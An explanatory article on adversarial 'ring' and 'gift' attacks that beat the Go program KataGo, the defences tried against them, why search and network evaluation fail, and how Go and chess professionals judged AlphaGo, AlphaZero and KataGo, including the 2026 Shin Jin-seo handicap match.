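By May 2023, the original adversary won only 6% of games when KataGo played without search, and none of 400 when KataGo used 1,600 visits. But after further training against the improved networks, the adversary won 47% at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000, still by capturing rings. Its win rate against Latest fell from 97% to 56% because the retraining had adapted it to a different set of mistakes.

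Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was the training already given to later KataGo networks. For the second, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case convolution caused the vulnerability.

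| Defended program | Attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | new ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
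| KataGo after nine rounds | separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer player | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence worked well against the attacks it had trained on. In the nine-round experiment, the improved KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against the previous round's adversary, as long as it had some search, but it failed when the attack changed. The successful attacks mostly changed the ring's size or position, or the group inside it. Tseng and colleagues say that a human defender can handle all these versions about equally well.

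The nine rounds still made KataGo harder to beat. The separately trained adversary, which used less than 5% of the defender's training computation, won most games against it at 512 visits. Against 4,096 visits, the adversary stopped improving at a 4% win rate. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues think a way to generate varied attacks with less computation might make a complete defence possible.

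In the gift attack, which doesn't involve a ring, KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo would then need to capture one back, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier board position, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. The mistake is odd because KataGo's input marks the moves this rule forbids, and giving up the stones gains nothing even without the rule. When KataGo searches more, the gift attack works less well than the ring attacks.

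KataGo's developers added positions from the gift attack and a new ring attack to its training data in February 2024. The May 2024 network was trained on some of these positions but still lost more than half its games to the oblong ring.

No one appears to have published an attack on a later KataGo network. KataGo's project news for spring 2025 covers larger boards and new networks but doesn't mention cyclic groups, so how well the networks of 2025 and 2026 defend against new ring attacks is unknown. The project's recent move to transformers may not solve the problem. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained misjudged rings even on an 11-line board, and it lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. But this transformer had far less training than KataGo and none of KataGo's hand-picked ring positions, so the result shows only that changing the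 architecture isn't enough by itself.

### What goes wrong inside the network

In the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu begins his explanation with how a convolutional network could count liberties. At each stone, the network takes a running total from the neighbour on one side, adds any liberties of that stone, and passes the new total to the neighbour on the other side. If the chain is a line or branches like a tree, the totals eventually become correct.

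When a message that counts liberties passes from stone to stone around a ring, it returns to where it started and counts the same liberties again. Suppose a ring of 20 stones has 4 liberties and each layer passes the message on by one stone. After 20 layers the total is 4, which is correct, but after 40 it is 8 and after 60 it is 12. To stop at 4, the network would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted.

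The correct rule is to count each empty point next to the chain once. Wu thinks that the networks learn something closer to a running total, which takes less memory and gives the same answer unless there is a large ring. The small ring of stones around a single eye causes no trouble, because it occurs constantly and a few layers can cover the whole shape. Wu estimates that large rings not already safe for another reason occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn the correct rule. He was over 70% confident in the general explanation.

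The best evidence that the ring itself causes KataGo's mistake comes from editing positions. Wu found that the mistake consistently disappears when he breaks the ring, even if the group inside stays surrounded. The mistake occurs whether the liberties are inside or outside the ring. Surrounded groups or complicated captures alone are therefore unlikely to explain it.

But KataGo's input already includes liberties, so a plain miscount is a less natural explanation for KataGo than for Leela Zero. Wu suggests two ways a miscount could still be the explanation. One is that the network may be learning to count what expert players count, which is the number of moves the opponent would realistically need to capture a chain. This number is more complicated than the number of liberties and can be higher. A chain with two liberties may take three moves to capture if the opponent first has to protect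 a stone.

He also suspects that the same error affects eyes, and recommends studying those first. If a partial eye is counted twice on its way round the ring, the network will register two eyes. In normal games, a group with two eyes is alive whatever surrounds it, so it would make sense for the network to ignore the enemy stones closing in. This fits KataGo's extreme confidence better than extra liberties do, because a group with many liberties can still die if it has no eyes.

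Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the error inside KataGo by comparing pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, with a complete ring in one and a broken ring in the other. Breaking the ring did not change the best move or the fate of any group, but KataGo's evaluation often changed dramatically. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board, but they showed no unusual difference when the ring was already broken in both positions. The same channels also differed between Latest and a network trained on ring positions.

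This links those channels to rings but doesn't show that the channels cause the mistake. Differences between the two networks begin to grow at around layer 21, before layer 26, so the channels may only be passing on an error from an earlier layer. The researchers did not patch the channels to see whether KataGo's evaluation improved.

The transformer result counts against part of Wu's explanation. A transformer can pass information between any two points in one layer, so it doesn't need to send totals from stone to stone. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, FAR AI's article on the later experiments, had blamed convolution but withdrew the idea. The transformer may still have learned a shortcut that fails on rings, because rings were presumably just as rare in its training games. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only against copies of itself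 never faces an opponent that deliberately builds rings.

### Why more search helps but doesn't solve it

Pelrine picked 10 games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary and found the last position in each where it could still have won. KataGo had played these games with 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then gave it more:

| Visits | Positions where KataGo ranked a winning move first |
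|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

Search helps when it reaches the capture, because the ring is then off the board and the network evaluates a position without it. If the capture comes three moves after the decisive mistake, a large search will usually find it.

Until then, though, the search depends on the network that misjudges the ring. Ordinary errors in a network's estimates partly cancel when the search averages over many positions. But the network makes the same error in every position where the ring is still on the board, so averaging doesn't remove it. The search is also unlikely to follow the line that captures the ring, because the early moves of that line look pointless if the ring is safe.

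An adversary can make this worse by delaying the capture. Against KataGo with 1,600 visits, the earlier adversary captured the ring an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. Against KataGo with 10 million visits, the final adversary captured it an average of 8.4 moves after that point. Each average comes from only 25 games, but the difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.014). In five positions from games that KataGo lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

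A program with unlimited search would never make a mistake, because it could play out every line to the end. But each extra move before the capture multiplies the number of lines to check, so the adversary needs only a few extra moves to put the capture beyond the reach of a limited search.

### A missing concept or an imperfect one?

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the best Go programs fail to represent a feature that human amateurs learn easily, even after training on many positions where it decides the game. If they are right, KataGo learned to judge life and death by something that works in nearly all normal games but fails on cyclic groups, rather than by what makes a group live.

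Wang and colleagues constructed a position that supports a similar view. Black can win by joining two of its groups whenever White plays between them. People find this easy, but when KataGo played against itself, Black lost 40% of the games. However, the position would never arise in a real game. A single mistake also loses, so KataGo may join the right groups most of the time and still fail.

The other reading is that KataGo has a concept of a living group that fails in rare cases, as people's concepts also do. Wu's account fits this reading. Both ways of counting are simple, and almost nothing in normal play distinguishes them, so a learner could learn the wrong one and still grasp the general idea. An experienced human player can also overlook that a large group is short of liberties. Nobody can train a program through a million games against a frozen copy of a person, so people may have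 weaknesses that no one has been able to find.

But people recover from such mistakes differently. A player who loses a ring can learn from one explanation that rings need eyes like any other group, and can then defend rings of every size. KataGo trained on ring positions for more than a year and still lost to a slightly different ring. Pelrine's wins also weaken the comparison with hidden human weaknesses. He only had to study some games to learn the attack, and a person who lost that way would soon stop making the same mistake.

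KataGo's concept of a living group doesn't meet the standard that a concept should still work in unfamiliar positions. These games can't show whether the network has a single internal quantity for "alive", but a probe trained on ordinary positions to read whether a group is alive could help. If the probe classified a doomed ring as alive, the network would probably have a general concept that it applies wrongly. If the probe gave no clear result on rings while KataGo's evaluation stayed confident, the evaluation would have to come from something else, such as a collection of more local patterns.

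## What Go and chess professionals concluded from the games

Strong players formed opinions about what these programs understand before anyone had examined the networks inside them. They could judge the programs only by their moves, but judging moves is their profession, and several changed their own play because of what they saw. It matters when each remark was made, because "AlphaGo" was the name of several programs of very different strength, and people often repeat a comment about one as if it applied to all.

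### Fan Hui's wall

Fan Hui lost all five of his formal games against AlphaGo in October 2015. In an interview with Nature, reprinted by Scientific American as *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, he said that people get tired or want so much to win that they make very big mistakes, while the program was strong and stable and "seems like a wall". He added that if nobody had told him it was a computer, he might have thought it was a real person who played a little strangely.

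Toby Manning of the British Go Association, who refereed AlphaGo's match against Fan Hui, told Nature that he couldn't tell from the moves which player was the program. He did notice that it played calmly, and wrote in *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* that it was not very aggressive as long as it wasn't behind. AlphaGo's value network had learned only to predict who would win, so the program gained nothing by taking risks to win by more. Its calm play, which might suggest patience or confidence in a person, could have come from that objective regardless of which concepts the network had learned.

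Manning also recorded some bad moves by AlphaGo. In one game, it gave away a very large corner, and he called its 60th move "particularly crass", but Fan then overreached and lost anyway. So "like a wall" means that the program rarely collapsed during a game, even though some of its moves were bad.

Hajin Lee, a Korean professional, commented on the records of four of the games for Manning's report. She found AlphaGo's strength impressive but doubted that it could play the world's best. She may have been right about the version she saw, since DeepMind rated the version that played Lee Sedol five months later almost 600 Elo points higher.

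### Lee Sedol and move 37

Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, played AlphaGo in Seoul in March 2016 and lost 4–1. In *AlphaGo*, the 2017 documentary about the match, he says he had thought of the program as a machine that calculated probabilities. He changed his mind when he saw it play move 37 of the second game, and called AlphaGo creative.

The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone to limit the territory it can make. Players usually make this move on the fourth line from the edge, against a stone on the third. AlphaGo played on the fifth line, which let Lee take solid territory on the fourth. Professionals thought this gave away too much.

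Fan Hui, who was by then advising DeepMind, said of the move, "It's not a human move. I've never seen a human play this ..." and kept repeating the word "beautiful". Cade Metz reported his words in Wired during the match, and the technology blog Six Colors (2016) excerpted the report. Google Arts & Culture quotes a match commentator, who said, "I think we're seeing an original move." According to ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’*, observers first took the move for a mistake, and Lee thought for 15 minutes before he replied.

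ITPro also calls the move a decisive factor in AlphaGo's win, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the move was original. Not all the professionals who commented on the day saw the move as decisive. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) collected their reactions after each game. Michael Redmond, an American 9-dan professional, praised the beauty of AlphaGo's opening, but the Korean 9-dan Yoo Changhyuk thought Lee lost because of mistakes he made in overtime.

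### How a search can choose a move that the policy rejects

According to Google, DeepMind's data put the chance that a human would play move 37 at 1 in 10,000. A policy network trained on human games produces this kind of estimate. It is reasonable to infer that search overrode the policy, although Google doesn't say so, because search rarely explores such an unlikely move unless the value estimates favour it.

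The selection rule that Wu gives for KataGo makes it possible to estimate how large the obstacle is. Suppose the policy gives one move a probability of 0.5 and another 0.0001, and that after 100,000 visits each has had 50,000. The bonuses are then:

- Likely move: 1.1 × 0.5 × 316 / 50,001 ≈ 0.0035
- Unlikely move: 1.1 × 0.0001 × 316 / 50,001 ≈ 0.0000007

The unlikely move needs an average value only about 0.0035 higher, or roughly a third of a percentage point in the chance of winning, for the search to keep dividing its visits equally. Once a search has examined a move thoroughly, the low probability the policy gave it hardly matters.

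The difficulty is in getting the search to examine the move at all. If the untried move starts 0.19 below the favourite, as in the example from KataGo's rule at the beginning, its bonus must grow to about that size before the search tries it:

1.1 × 0.0001 × √N = 0.19, so N ≈ 3 million visits

AlphaGo's rule used different settings, so this is not an estimate of what happened in Seoul. It suggests that either AlphaGo's search explored unlikely moves more, or the policy guiding it gave move 37 a probability above 1 in 10,000.

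If the inference is right, move 37 doesn't show that the policy network had learned the idea behind the move. The search had to try the move, and the value network and fast playouts had to rate the positions that followed highly. Much of what impressed the professionals may therefore have been the value network's evaluation of how the centre of the board would turn out. Nobody has published an analysis of that network's activity in this position, so it is unclear whether the evaluation used a general concept.

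### Move 78

Lee won the fourth game with move 78, a white stone in the middle of AlphaGo's position. Google also describes this move as a 1 in 10,000 choice. Redmond called it brilliant and credited it with the win. Another Go champion called it the "hand of god", according to New America's *Be Like Lee*.

The move's low probability may explain why AlphaGo allowed it, since the search behind the program's own earlier moves would have given few visits to such an unlikely reply. But it can't explain the mistake that Hassabis reports AlphaGo made at move 79, because the stone was then on the board and AlphaGo could use its whole search to find an answer. Hassabis wrote on Twitter during the game that the value network had put AlphaGo's chances of winning at about 70% at move 79, and that its estimate did not fall sharply until around move 87.

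With move 37, search and evaluation apparently led AlphaGo to depart from a human habit and play a good move. In the fourth game, the same combination failed to detect that AlphaGo was losing, probably because the value estimates were wrong, as they are when KataGo misjudges a ring of stones. A professional watching could identify the brilliant moves and the blunder, but not which part of the program produced them.

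After that game, the Korean 9-dan Song Taegon thought Lee had begun to understand AlphaGo better and expected the fifth game to be far closer. It stayed close almost to the end, but Lee lost.

Lee told reporters after the match that AlphaGo's moves had made him wonder whether the moves he knew were right. Ten years later, he was less positive about its effect on Go. In an MIT Technology Review interview, quoted in the chess forum post *Article* (towforce, 2026), he said he had learned Go as an art, but "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art."

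### The games of 2017

Ke Jie of China, then the world's top-ranked player, lost 3–0 to AlphaGo Master in May 2017. According to The New York Times, he said after the first game that AlphaGo had still played quite like a human the year before but had become like a god of Go. Fan's impression of a slightly strange person is consistent with this, because the program he played was rated more than 1,700 Elo points below Master.

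DeepMind then released 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself. Shi Yue, another leading Chinese professional, said they were how he imagined "games from far in the future". His remark appears in Nextgov's October 2017 article *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans*. The players quoted there were describing an older version of AlphaGo, whose training had started from human games. They had not seen AlphaGo Zero's games, although the article has often been read as a verdict on that version.

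Redmond, who spent months recording commentaries on the 50 games, said in the same article that people's knowledge of Go is most useful along the sides and in the corners. AlphaGo was less biased towards those areas, he said, and so could make impressive moves in the centre. He found some of its opening moves so hard to explain that other players gave up on them. He also suspected that people might still play some joseki better than AlphaGo. Joseki are standard sequences, usually in a corner, that leave both sides with a fair result, and professionals have analysed some of them for generations.

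KataGo's developers later had to supplement self-play with variations of the flying dagger joseki, which supports this suspicion. Redmond had noticed a plausible weakness of self-play from the moves alone, but he couldn't check it at the time because both copies of AlphaGo tended to avoid such sequences.

Fan wrote DeepMind's commentaries on the games with help from two Chinese professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, Fan explains that they thought an unusual early exchange in the third game lost nothing, while one of Black's blocking moves would strike professionals as soft. These are judgements about whether a move works, and they are much weaker evidence of why the program chose it.

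### What professionals took from the programs

The clearest change in human play was the early 3-3 invasion. Many games begin with a stone on a corner star point, on the fourth line from both edges. The opponent can invade underneath it, on the third line from both edges, and live in the corner. Professionals used to consider an early invasion bad because it gives the defender a wall of stones facing a mostly empty board.

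In the American Go E-Journal (2017), Redmond notes early 3-3 invasions in only two of AlphaGo Master's 60 online games, but about 40 invasions in the 50 self-play games, some of which had several. Either the program's preference had changed a great deal between the two sets, or perhaps its human opponents had given it fewer opportunities.

Professionals were trying the invasion in tournaments by 2017, but Nextgov reports that they made no consistent gain, perhaps because they did not know how to follow it up. The European Go Federation's *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof* predicted that joseki books would need rewriting, but warned that it was too early to discard the star point.

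Players also grew more willing to use shoulder hits early and high on the board, with Move 37 as their model. This change is harder to document than the invasion, because players had always used shoulder hits in some positions and their value depends on stones far away.

Players also began to rely less on traditional local sequences. Baker and Fan (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, wrote that players of all levels were re-evaluating "centuries of inherited knowledge". This was DeepMind's own account of its program's influence, but some players did experiment with ignoring the 3-3 invasion and playing elsewhere, an idea that the European Go Federation's article says sounds absurd but can no longer be dismissed. Ke Jie began the last game of his match with a stone on a 3-3 point in an empty corner, as a photograph in Google's *AlphaGo’s next move* (2017) shows.

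Go players still memorise sequences, but they have replaced many of the old ones with sequences that programs recommend, some more than 50 moves long. According to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, the moves of South Korea's Shin Jin-seo, now the top-ranked player, match the programs' choices more than 37% of the time. The interview article that towforce quotes says that even top players like him don't understand all of the programs' moves. A professional who plays a 3-3 invasion may have learned a new idea about the value of walls, or may know only that programs now recommend the move.

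### Measuring the change

Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured how professional Go play changed from 1950 to 2021. They analysed 5.86 million moves, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, they used a superhuman Go program to compare the professional's chance of winning after it with the chance after the program's preferred move. A move gets the top score of 100 if it is as good as the program's, and loses a point for every percentage point of winning chances it gives up.

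After superhuman programs appeared, professionals more often played novel moves, meaning moves that no earlier game in the record had reached by the same sequence. Their decisions also improved.

| Quantity in the regression | Estimate, in points of decision quality |
|---|---|
| Change after superhuman programs appeared | +0.598 |
| Novel moves compared with familiar ones, before | −0.608 |
| Change in that difference afterwards | +0.515 |

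The gain of 0.6 percentage points is an average per move. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so the gains would total about 18 percentage points of winning chances if they simply added up. They don't add up exactly, because a player who is already far ahead or behind has less to lose from each mistake. The last two rows suggest that novel moves went from clearly worse than familiar ones to almost as good.

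The study tested whether the improvement came from memorising the programs' moves and concluded that memorisation was not the whole explanation. Its title claims only that AI "can" improve decisions by increasing novelty. The data can't establish more, because every professional was exposed to the new programs at about the same time, leaving no comparison group that trained without them.

Some of the measured improvement is also automatic, because the judge is a program and players who imitate programs will agree with it more. This is less worrying than it would be with a human judge, because the programs beat professionals. The programs' known weaknesses with large rings of stones rarely matter in openings, which are the part of the game the data cover.

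Professionals learned something from these programs that helped them in their own games, where they could not use the programs' search. We can't tell from the scores whether they learned general concepts or better choices in particular positions.

### AlphaZero in the eyes of chess players

Former world chess champion Garry Kasparov wrote in a December 2018 editorial for Science that AlphaZero valued the activity of its pieces above material and preferred positions that looked risky and aggressive to him. He argued that because AlphaZero had taught itself, its style reflected the truth about chess instead of its programmers' prejudices.

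Grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, a women's international master, studied AlphaZero's games for their book *Game Changer*. They write that AlphaZero often gives up pawns or pieces to restrict the enemy king, keeps its own pieces mobile, and advances a rook's pawn towards the opponent's castled king to create a lasting weakness. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had influenced him and that he had become a very different player in style.

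Long-term sacrifices are among the best evidence of learned judgement in the games. Calculation is enough to explain why a player gives up a knight to win a rook five moves later. But when none of the lines the search examines leads to a gain of material or checkmate, the decision has to depend on how the value network evaluates the positions at the ends of those lines. The network must therefore have given high values to positions in which AlphaZero was behind in material. This agrees with McGrath and colleagues' finding that king safety and mobility help to predict the network's value estimate.

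Kasparov's claim about truth goes further than the evidence. AlphaZero's choice of openings varied between training runs, so some of its preferences depend on chance. Kasparov was also a famous attacking player, and said he was pleased to see a style much like his own.

A program's style can mislead people about how it learned. Strong players also found DeepMind's searchless transformer aggressive, although it had learned from Stockfish rather than from self-play. An aggressive style doesn't show that a program's sacrifices work, so someone has to check them.

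### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, the Korea Baduk Association organised a match in Seoul between Shin Jin-seo and KataGo to mark ten years since Lee's match with AlphaGo. Shin began each game with two handicap stones. He had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) adds that KataGo was not allowed to calculate during Shin's turns.

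| Date | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | 245 |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 |

KataGo could examine about 26,000 variations in 20 seconds, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily. Wang and colleagues consider an older KataGo network superhuman at a few hundred playouts, which is far less search if a variation means roughly one visit. The short time limit did not reduce KataGo to human strength.

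The two stones were worth about 18 points, and broadcasters' programs gave Shin a 99% chance of winning before the first move. That figure assumes that both sides will play about as well as the program that produced it, so it doesn't estimate his chances against KataGo. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that Shin had never beaten a similarly strong program with two stones in practice. He lost the first game despite starting with the same 99% chance. An unfamiliar approach move troubled him early, and he lost the rest of his lead when he miscalculated in the lower right corner.

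The Korea Times says that Shin had spent months studying KataGo. He planned to keep the lead that the handicap gave him and avoid fights, since every complication gives the stronger side more chances to gain. When KataGo invaded a corner at the 3-3 point in the second game, he answered with one of the longest joseki, which Yangcheng Evening News identifies as the flying dagger. He played more than 50 moves of it without a mistake, which settled a quarter of the board within minutes. He used memorised moves, many of which came from programs, to leave KataGo less room to outcalculate him.

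He did start a fight at move 102 of that game, cutting KataGo's large central group in two after checking that he had enough time left to calculate. His estimated winning chances fell to 89% at one point, and he said later that KataGo's aggressive play had briefly made him think he would lose. He kept closer to his plan in the third game. According to Tiền Phong's *Một 'bước đi thần thánh' vượt xa trí tuệ nhân tạo*, he avoided complicated fighting and gave up some territory in the upper right to build a framework that became a large territory. His estimated chances never fell below 95%.

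After the match, Shin told reporters that AI's weakness "seems to be that it is too perfect", because it doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind. This need not contradict what he said about KataGo's aggression two days earlier, since a program can attack hard without gambling. A human professional who gives a handicap often plays moves that are unsound but difficult to answer, hoping for a mistake. KataGo's search looks for its opponent's best replies, and its network learned from games against an equally strong opponent, so a trap that a good reply refutes will usually get a low value, even if most people would fall into it.

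Shin's remark therefore describes KataGo's behaviour well, and the way the program works explains that behaviour. But KataGo is "perfect" only in a limited sense. It still makes elementary mistakes with large rings, and a perfect player of handicap games would also know which mistakes people are likely to make.

### What the match result means

Some press coverage overstated the result. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* doesn't mention the handicap in its headline or opening sentences, and those sentences say that Shin became the first human to defeat KataGo on 21 July. He had already won a game on 19 July, and Kellin Pelrine had beaten KataGo in even games years before by capturing rings of stones. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* more accurately calls the result the first official series win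 over KataGo under this match's conditions.

Shin had said before the games that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible, and he said afterwards that his win did not compare with Lee's single victory in 2016. He also said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. Three games are too few to show whether he could, because a player with a one in three chance of winning each game would still win at least two of the three about 26% of the time.

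The result surprised many experts, who had thought that even one win would be a success. Some analysts had suggested that a human might need a six-stone handicap. Park Jung-sang, a 9-dan professional who commented on the match, believed that people would have struggled even with three stones if they hadn't had ten years of training with AI. He may be right, but no match from before 2016 allows a direct comparison, and Shin might have been an exceptional player in any period.

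### How far to trust expert testimony

Professionals have often misjudged how strong these programs are. Fan expected to beat AlphaGo before their match, and in 2026 Shin did better than many experts expected. Since professionals can misjudge even strength, which games measure directly, their views about a program's hidden concepts call for at least as much caution as their estimates of its strength.

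Go and chess professionals have nearly always played AlphaGo and its successors with search switched on, so they couldn't tell whether a good move came from the network itself or from the search. The few exceptions include players who faced KataGo's searchless bots on the KGS server, but most left no account of what they noticed.

Redmond said that people learn and discuss Go through stories about what each move is for, and that his hardest task as a commentator was to "attach stories" to AlphaGo's moves. Such a story can help people learn even if it is wrong about the program. If a commentator says that a move "aims at the weak group on the left", the network may represent that weakness, or it may have picked the move because similar shapes usually led to wins.

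Professionals notice habits that Elo ratings don't measure, such as AlphaGo starting to invade corners early, or AlphaZero repeatedly giving up material for lasting pressure. A habit that recurs in many different positions suggests that the value network consistently prefers certain kinds of position, since accidents of search are unlikely to produce the same pattern so often. Researchers can then look for the relevant properties inside the network. Kramnik's opinions on AlphaZero's training were especially useful for this because he gave them before he saw the probe results.

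Expert testimony is most convincing when it leads to a prediction that could fail, which praise for move 37 does not. Pelrine expected KataGo to misjudge rings of stones, and he beat it repeatedly with a plan based on that. Shin thought he should settle the board early to leave KataGo little room to complicate the game. This approach also worked, although in only two games and with an 18-point head start. The players didn't need to know how the network represents a position, and their results don't reveal it.
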